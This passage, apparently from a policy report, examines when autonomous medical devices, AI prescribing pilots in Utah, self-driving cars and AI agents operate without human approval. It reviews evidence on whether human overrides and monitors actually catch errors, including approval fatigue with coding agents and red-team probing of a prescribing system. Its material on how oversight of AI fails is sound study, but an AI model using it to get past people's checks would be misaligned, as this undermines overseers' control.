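Sedasys predates the FDA's general guidance on this type of technology, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The guidance covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and other devices that adjust treatment to a patient's measurements. It is not binding, and the FDA warns in it that implants may need additional precautions. Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the final version added examples of devices and risks that manufacturers should consider.

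The FDA recommends that a device detect when it can no longer treat the patient safely and switch to a fallback mode. For example, if a sensor disconnects, a drug pump might alert staff and continue at a preset rate. The fallback should not impede anyone who needs to take over. The manufacturer should also consider how quickly the user can react and whether they can reach the controls. Like a drone's lost-link plan, a preset rate may be wrong by the time the device uses it.

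A clinician who takes over from an automated device needs to know why the automation stopped, how much drug the patient has received, and how the patient's vital signs have changed. When the clinician turns the automation back on, the device should prompt them to enter any treatment the patient received in the meantime. Otherwise it could miss the manual doses and give too much of the drug.

Automation can hide the signs that would normally alert a clinician. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, a device may keep their blood pressure normal by giving more and more medication, so the blood-pressure alarm stays silent while the patient gets worse. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when it approaches its limits.

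If a device's instructions rely on the user to notice an emergency and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. The FDA suggests testing in real clinical use when a simulation might miss important mistakes. It also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience failed alarms and their own overconfidence in the automation.

This last recommendation is especially valuable because a person can have a working stop button and still fail to press it in time. NHTSA's published terms for Zoox required remote assistants to be trained and attentive, though a company can promise this more easily than it can demonstrate it.

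The guidance has a significant gap for newer software because it gives no specific recommendations for designing machine-learning algorithms. It calls for manufacturers to describe how they trained and tested any such algorithm, and recommends that they discuss their design and test plans with the FDA.

### New devices in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 version of the guidance is still in effect. In an added notice, the FDA tells manufacturers to consult its revised quality-management regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026. That regulation incorporates an international standard for manufacturers' quality systems and does not create a right to override a device.

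The FDA continued to authorise closed-loop devices in 2025. In February it approved a Medtronic brain implant that adjusts its stimulation for Parkinson's disease in response to brain signals. On December 3 it cleared a new version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm. If the system receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than a preprogrammed background rate of insulin, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents.

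On February 3, 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic software that acts when it predicts low glucose. According to the agency's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), the software has no user interface, so the wearer has to control it through a compatible pump or an app. The wearer can therefore override the software only if that separate product is working properly.

Automated dosing is also spreading beyond type 1 diabetes. Innolitics lists Medtronic's SmartGuard software for adults with type 2 diabetes and for people aged 7 or over with type 1. People with type 2 diabetes usually still produce some insulin, so evidence from one group may not apply to the other.

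### The argument from speed

The usual justification for these devices is that patients need treatment faster or more often than a clinician can provide it, and that the device can take only a few, limited actions. The argument is strongest for defibrillators, because patients would often die waiting for a human. It is also strong for insulin pumps, which make 288 decisions a day, many while the wearer is asleep.

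Of these devices, Sedasys has the weakest claim to need independence, because it worked beside a clinician who was already watching the patient. Its main attraction was to let more people give propofol, with closer monitoring than usual. It makes sense that the FDA demanded the most human backup for this device.

Limits on a device's actions are less protective than they may seem. The iLet can deliver only insulin, in capped amounts, but its 24-unit limit for a meal is more than many six-year-olds need in a whole day. The cap might prevent an extreme error in an adult, but a young child's safety depends on the software choosing a much smaller dose. The clearance summary also lists no limit on total daily insulin.

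Defibrillators that deliver shocks without human approval can save lives, but they can also shock patients who don't need it. In MADIT-II, a trial of 1,232 people with heart damage from an earlier heart attack, 14.2 percent of those with a defibrillator died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8 percent of those without one. But Daubert and colleagues reported in 2008 that 11.5 percent of the defibrillator patients in that trial had received at least one inappropriate shock, and that almost a third of all shock episodes were inappropriate. These shocks often occur because the device misclassifies a fast but less dangerous rhythm as a deadly one, and the patient may be fully conscious at the time.

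A later trial, MADIT-RIT, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings and found that many of these errors came from acting too soon (Moss and colleagues, 2012). With conventional settings, the device treated a heart rate of 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, and about 20 percent of patients received inappropriate treatment, including painless pacing. That fell to about 5 percent when the device waited 60 seconds at rates from 170 to 199, and to about 4 percent when it treated only rates of 200 or more. About 3 percent of patients in this last group died, compared with 7 percent under conventional settings.

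The need for speed can justify letting a device act without a human, but not having it act as fast as it can. Some heart rhythms that look dangerous stop on their own, and a longer delay before treatment gives them time to do so. Patients in MADIT-RIT benefited from better software settings, without any change in how quickly a person could intervene.

It is harder to measure how often automated pumps give too much insulin, because people with diabetes also have dangerous lows when they choose their own doses. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, an open-source insulin system, for six months. They had 18.7 severe hypoglycaemia events per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. The earlier figure came from participants' own reports, and people may have joined because they were having trouble, so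 Loop probably caused only part of the fall. The study attributed one of the 51 events to Loop.

Larger datasets give less detail about the cause. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, describes data from over 100,000 users of Medtronic's 780G pump, who spent an average of 2 percent of their time, or about half an hour a day, below the target glucose range. The data don't show how much of this time the pump caused. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA cleared a controller of this type, it warned that incorrect doses and delays could still occur.

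There is less evidence on rare harms for the iLet. The four trials in the meta-analysis *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* each lasted only 13 weeks, and the closed-loop review found no published data from everyday use when it was written. The FDA can require manufacturers of these controllers to collect safety data after the devices go on sale, but its clearance summary for the iLet does not mention a follow-up study.

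## When may software diagnose or prescribe without a doctor's approval?

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening result from a medical image without a clinician also interpreting the image. A specialist has no veto over the result. The device, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness.

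Diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years, so the argument from speed does not apply to IDx-DR. The case for it is that many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and a primary care clinic could test them during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs both retinas. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, it tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it advises another test in 12 months. It gives no result when the pictures are too poor.

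Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a few hours' training. Expert graders in Wisconsin made the reference diagnosis from more detailed images. Of the 819 people with both results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The targets set in advance were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

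The software therefore missed 25 people, about one in eight of those with the disease, and would have told them to come back in a year. That is a poor result for people who would otherwise have seen a specialist, but a good one for those who would not have been examined at all. The trial measured accuracy and did not track patients' eyesight, so it cannot show which group matters more.

The FDA attached special controls, which now apply to all retinal diagnostic software of this type. Manufacturers must supply clinical data on accuracy and on how often the images are usable, train operators, test whether the training works, and set out which software changes could affect safety. IDx-DR was authorised only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera. People with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters were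 to see a specialist instead. IDx-DR looks for only one disease, so a patient who skips the specialist because of a negative result could have untreated glaucoma.

A specialist who reads an image is normally liable for missing something. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, has argued that the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should accept liability when clinics use it properly, and the company has carried malpractice insurance for this purpose. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. The FDA's special controls do not require makers to accept liability, so patients depend on the company's own commitment.

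### Utah's promise not to enforce the law

The FDA had no human-approval rule to waive for IDx-DR. Utah law, however, allows only licensed people to prescribe, and the state has agreed not to enforce parts of that law against certain companies. This makes Utah's programme the closest case so far to a true waiver of human approval.

Utah grants exemptions through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between a company, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the industry. The legislature created the office in 2024. The office cannot grant an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app for teenagers and one for a dental diagnosis tool.

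In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose software renews prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is the signed text, despite the word "draft". The division promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software approved, as long as the doctor does nothing else and has no direct contact with the patient.

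That second promise is unusual. A pharmacist could receive a prescription with a doctor's name on it even though no doctor had looked at the case. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI system, which at least keeps them from assuming that a doctor reviewed it.

The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 more. More than two months had passed by the time the state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. The original term ended in October 2026, so the pilot needs an extension or a new agreement to continue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. Utah is therefore much freer to end the pilot than NHTSA is to end Zoox's commercial exemption.

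### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

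The software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Even with these limits, its original list had 192 entries, from vitamins and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and heart failure drugs.

Doctors' involvement falls in three stages. Nolla Health, which began a pilot for acne in October 2026, follows the same pattern with smaller numbers:

| Doctor's role | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
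|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | A second stage of 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10 percent, monthly | A weekly sample |

Published accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Dinsmore describes the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10 percent sample. The agreement lists nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would require doctors to review 2,250 renewals before the software acted alone. If the threshold is instead 250 patients across all 192 medicines, doctors might see some drugs once or not at all.

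The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage. As with Zoox's first 50 cars, a regulator has to judge, without a published standard, whether the early results are good enough.

Doctronic must report every month how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the software agreed. It must also report complaints and any patient harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction may well go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of Doctronic, so the company could report honestly and still miss serious cases.

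### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic has to cover claims against the state. The agreement does not require insurance, although Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance for the AI itself.

However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. This was probably the most valuable correction to the pilot, because malpractice insurance does little for patients if the terms of service block their claims.

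Utah applied the lesson in its next contract, signed with Nolla's parent company. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars user terms that limit liability for harm from the software's outputs. It also starts the 12 months on the day the product becomes available.

### What the Doctronic pilot has found

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any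 benefit.

The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The State of Utah reports in its slides that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software tended to be too cautious.

Those results are encouraging, but they come from the stage in which a doctor still approved every renewal. The pilot was in that stage in May 2026. Also, if more than a quarter of requests still need a doctor, the software saves less work than its promoters hope, and Doctronic will have a commercial reason to make it less cautious once doctors no longer approve every renewal.

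The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. One reason is that the doctor and the software may have the same incomplete information. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, both may approve an unsafe renewal, which would count as agreement.

### The medical board's objections

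Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20, 2026, asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may have stopped working. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

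The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They offered to share data with the board and complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting.

The reply is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but a weaker answer to the board's main worry about software renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Even with the later safeguards the officials described, including random checks and a patient's right to ask for a doctor at any time, most renewals would get no individual review.

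The office gave a fuller defence in its May memorandum, comparing the software with how renewals actually happen. Doctors often approve them from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm, and the office cited an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking medicines as prescribed. On this view, the board was comparing Doctronic with a careful consultation that many patients never get.

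I think this is the right comparison, although the office conceded that it is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, published the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's software cannot. The office also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main subject.

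Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office reasoned that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. But in the same memorandum it proposed laboratory tests for patients on certain blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, so the list evidently still included some of those medicines.

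The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The state later reported removing one drug, presumably flecainide. Flecainide had passed reviews by both the company and the state's outside experts, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted the board sooner.

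### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Doctronic's software continues a treatment that a clinician chose, while Nolla's chooses the first treatment, though for a much less dangerous condition. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The pilot began on October 5, 2026 and runs for a year.

Adults in Utah submit facial images and answer structured questions, and the software selects from pre-approved treatments. It offers only products applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla found that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations in real cases. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and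 that this programme "was built to be the opposite".

If clinicians would disagree with 4 percent of the software's decisions, that would affect about 4 of the first 100 patients, and a doctor could correct each prescription before it went out. In the second stage, doctors lose this veto and would find out about roughly 20 such decisions among 500 patients only afterwards. Many of these disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, and with daily review the doctor could contact a patient who had used the cream only once or twice.

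### Which errors can a doctor still reverse?

A doctor can cancel a prescription until the patient collects the medicine, but after that can only tell the patient to stop taking it. A pharmacist can also refuse to fill the prescription. In both pilots the pharmacist is the last person who can block it, though a busy pharmacist may know little more about the patient than the software does.

With most acne creams, stopping treatment is enough to correct a mistake, because irritated skin usually recovers. Exceptions include retinoids, a common group of acne treatments that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. By contrast, a patient who should no longer be taking the blood thinner apixaban could have a bleed in the brain, and a review the following week would not undo the damage. Wrongly refusing the drug is also dangerous, since stopping it early raises the risk of a stroke. Refusing a request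 is therefore not a safe default for the software unless a doctor reviews the request quickly.

The length of the supply also matters, because a 90-day renewal can leave a patient on the wrong drug for three months, whereas an iLet pump can revise its dosing five minutes after a poor decision. In Doctronic's third stage, doctors would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. A patient with 90-day supplies renews about four times a year, so if the sample is random, the chance that a doctor sees at least one of that patient's renewals in a year is between 19 and 34 percent. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover that the software keeps making the same mistake, but it does little for the patient who receives the first wrong prescription.

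It would make more sense to relax review drug by drug, starting with those whose harms are mild and reversible. The office moved in this direction in May, when it proposed extra checks for apixaban and two similar drugs. Patients would answer screening questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. These terms would restore human control for some of the riskiest drugs on the list, even after the software's first 1,250 patients.

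### Federal law and a permanent rule in Utah

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. Federal law requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law", which may be one reason Doctronic's agreement provides for a named human prescriber. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device rules, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. That exemption is hard to apply when no professional reviews the decision before the patient receives the drug.

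The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Congress has not passed it. Other states could still follow Utah. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, created a programme that lets accepted companies test systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need.

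In October 2026, Utah added pilots by August AI, whose app will authorise routine prescription refills, and Expect Fitness, which designs pelvic floor exercise plans. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

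On November 24, the office published draft language for a permanent law, which it hopes to refine before the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. Directive systems act under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterward. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". The draft would also hold the company liable as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

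Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if it covers the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives that output. Doctronic's first 250 patients and Nolla's first 100 would get this kind of review. A doctor's check of every prescription the next morning would not qualify.

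## Does keeping a human able to intervene make a system safer?

Like most requirements for a human override, Utah's draft definition of a meaningful review is based on the assumption that the human will catch mistakes. A company that asks for an exemption has to argue instead that leaving the human out doesn't necessarily make the system less safe.

The best argument for removing the human override is that people make poor backups. Someone who rarely has to intervene stops paying attention, needs several seconds to regain control, and may then do the wrong thing. Designers who rely on that person may also leave out automatic protection that would have worked better.

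The best argument for keeping an override is that people can handle situations the designers did not foresee. Even someone who cannot fix a problem may be able to stop it from spreading, and a person in charge is accountable for the result. Both sides have good evidence, but much of it concerns different kinds of override.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

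| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

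The software repeatedly switched its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A human driver is supposed to compensate for such failures, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

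The operator was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. On this account, operators pay less attention as the software becomes more reliable.

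But about 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the same operator that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert but did not keep watching without one.

Uber's design depended on her watching. The software delayed braking to avoid reacting to false alarms and gave her no alert during that second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos.

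The crash is strong evidence against relying on a person as the main emergency brake. It does not show that an empty driver's seat would have been safer, because the car would have hit the pedestrian without an operator too. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

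### How long does it take to regain control?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after an alert or a hazard. A car at 45 mph covers about 55 metres in that time. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and these were some of the larger effects:

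| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound alert instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |

The figures for closed eyes and sound alerts come from only a few studies. A slow takeover does not always mean the driver is incapable, because people take longer when they have more time, as the last row shows. In urgent situations, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

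Drivers can take over faster on real roads. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including one on 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. Those drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, probably because they were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure may not apply to a commuter reading email. Liang and colleagues also point out that averages obscure a minority of drivers who need much longer and are the most likely to crash.

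To take over safely, a driver has to touch the controls, understand the situation and choose what to do. The studies in the review recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of warning, which left an average of six seconds after the driver first responded. At 45 mph, a car travels about 175 metres during the driver's first response and those six seconds. If the warning comes very early, however, the driver may dismiss it as a false alarm.

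Alerts help, but it is unclear how much. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts saved 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, reports a 64.7 percent reduction. An alert is useful only if the software detects that a human needs to intervene, and in Tempe it did not detect this until far too late.

These results support leaving the steering wheel out of a robotaxi, at least for dangers that develop in two or three seconds. A passenger who is not watching the road would usually react too late. If the software can give ten seconds' warning, the passenger could realistically take over, but the car can usually slow to a stop by itself in that time.

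### How often do interventions succeed?

The success rate of human intervention is hard to calculate because companies record crashes more reliably than prevented ones. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents that happened while the software was driving between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car instead. That was probably the better outcome, but it counts as a crash. If the operator had avoided both cars, the event would not be on the list.

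*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to providing a success rate for takeovers. The researchers collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled their own speed and steering, but the drivers had to keep supervising them. In 2,031 of the clips they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

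In 78.5 percent of these cases, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five before. The drivers had taken over in the middle of a developing conflict, and braking takes time to work, so this does not mean that they made things worse. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds, with a median of 2.1 seconds. Longer conflicts did not necessarily end in a crash.

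The researchers also examined 749 safety-critical takeovers, including 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings do not establish whether the automation had failed to detect that vehicle. But they suggest that drivers sometimes respond to hazards the software has missed, which is the strongest reason to keep drivers involved.

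However, the sample includes only cases in which a driver took over. It leaves out drivers who were looking at their phones and never reacted, and nobody knows how many of the conflicts the software would have resolved without help. The sample is therefore evidence that attentive drivers can often rescue a situation, but it can't be used to estimate how often drivers are paying attention.

### People who review an algorithm's decisions

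Much of the research on human oversight concerns people who receive a recommendation and then make the decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for this kind of oversight in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. He concluded that most evidence shows people cannot do what the policies expect of them.

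People both trust algorithms too much and override them badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice, typically to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explaining how the algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's own survey includes an important exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff had other information about each family, so they could notice a problem without relying on the score.

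Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they start. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, and a company that cites his work to support removing an override should be prepared to meet the same burden of proof.

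Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent and people 55 percent. Together they scored 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

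This is a serious problem for any plan to have people approve the decisions of software that outperforms them. But average accuracy treats all errors alike, so a reviewer who wrongly overrules ten harmless decisions and prevents one death lowers accuracy while probably making the system safer. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Neither this analysis nor Green's article tests a person who lets a machine run and stops it when something goes wrong.

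### Supervising AI agents

Research on agents comes closer to that situation, though there is still little of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

Frequent requests for approval seem to tire people. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. New users already let the agent work without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

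*Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's unofficial summary of the same research, puts the share above 40 percent for experienced users and reports that their interrupt rate rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent. If those figures are right, experienced users give up many of their vetoes but use the stop command more often. The figures do not show how many interruptions prevented harm.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation. People typically stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, such as an agent skipping the terms and conditions, and almost always checked when the agent asked for confirmation before placing an order. But they focused so much on the agent's path that they became less aware of the manipulative designs around it.

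Some studies find that agents perform better with human help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work on three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that let people guide the agent during the task. They could supply preferences and context that the agent lacked, which is more useful than questioning a finished answer. This benefit may shrink as agents improve, though agents cannot work out preferences that nobody has told them.

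It is also difficult to check whether a supervisor is paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent with planted defects, warns that someone may be thinking hard while doing little, or checking superficially while clicking constantly. Regulators face the same difficulty with Zoox's remote assistants, since an activity log can show that an assistant was at the desk, but not that they would have noticed a problem.

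### Who answers for a mistake?

A human override can put the blame on the wrong person, even though it is meant to keep someone accountable. In Tempe, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had designed the braking delay and removed the second operator. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she could not have changed either of Uber's decisions.

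Green warns that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the front-line staff who use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that responsibility should trace back to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who could do neither would not meet that standard, whatever their job title.

A law can also hold someone responsible for a system that has no human override. Utah's draft would do this by making the company liable. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent errors, but it doesn't stop an error already in progress.

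### When does each kind of override help?

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available intervention is effective. If each condition holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the overseer prevents only about half of the harm. The overseer may also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. An override therefore makes a system safer only if

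*error rate × share of errors prevented > rate of needless interventions × share of those that cause harm.*

Suppose a car's software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once in 10,000 trips, and a human driver prevents half of these crashes. The driver also takes over needlessly once in 1,000 trips, and one in 100 of these needless takeovers causes a crash. Over a million trips, the driver prevents 50 crashes and causes 10. If the software becomes ten times safer and the driver behaves as before, the driver prevents 5 crashes and still causes 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how a driver who gets no worse can begin to cause more crashes than they prevent as the software improves.

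The evidence for having a person take over is weakest when they have to do it suddenly. The takeover studies and the Tempe crash both suggest that automatic braking is a better defence than a human takeover against a danger that appears within a few seconds. Taking over is still valuable when there is time to prepare, such as when a field crew moves a stranded robotaxi.

**Stopping** is easier for the person, who has to recognise that something is wrong but does not have to diagnose it or do the machine's job. A needless stop may also do less damage than a needless swerve. If one in 1,000 needless stops caused a crash, a person who could stop the safer car in time to prevent the same 5 crashes would cause only 1. In practice, a remote assistant would miss many of the fastest dangers. The machine also has to stop somewhere safe, which is harder for a drone in flight than for a car on an empty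 street.

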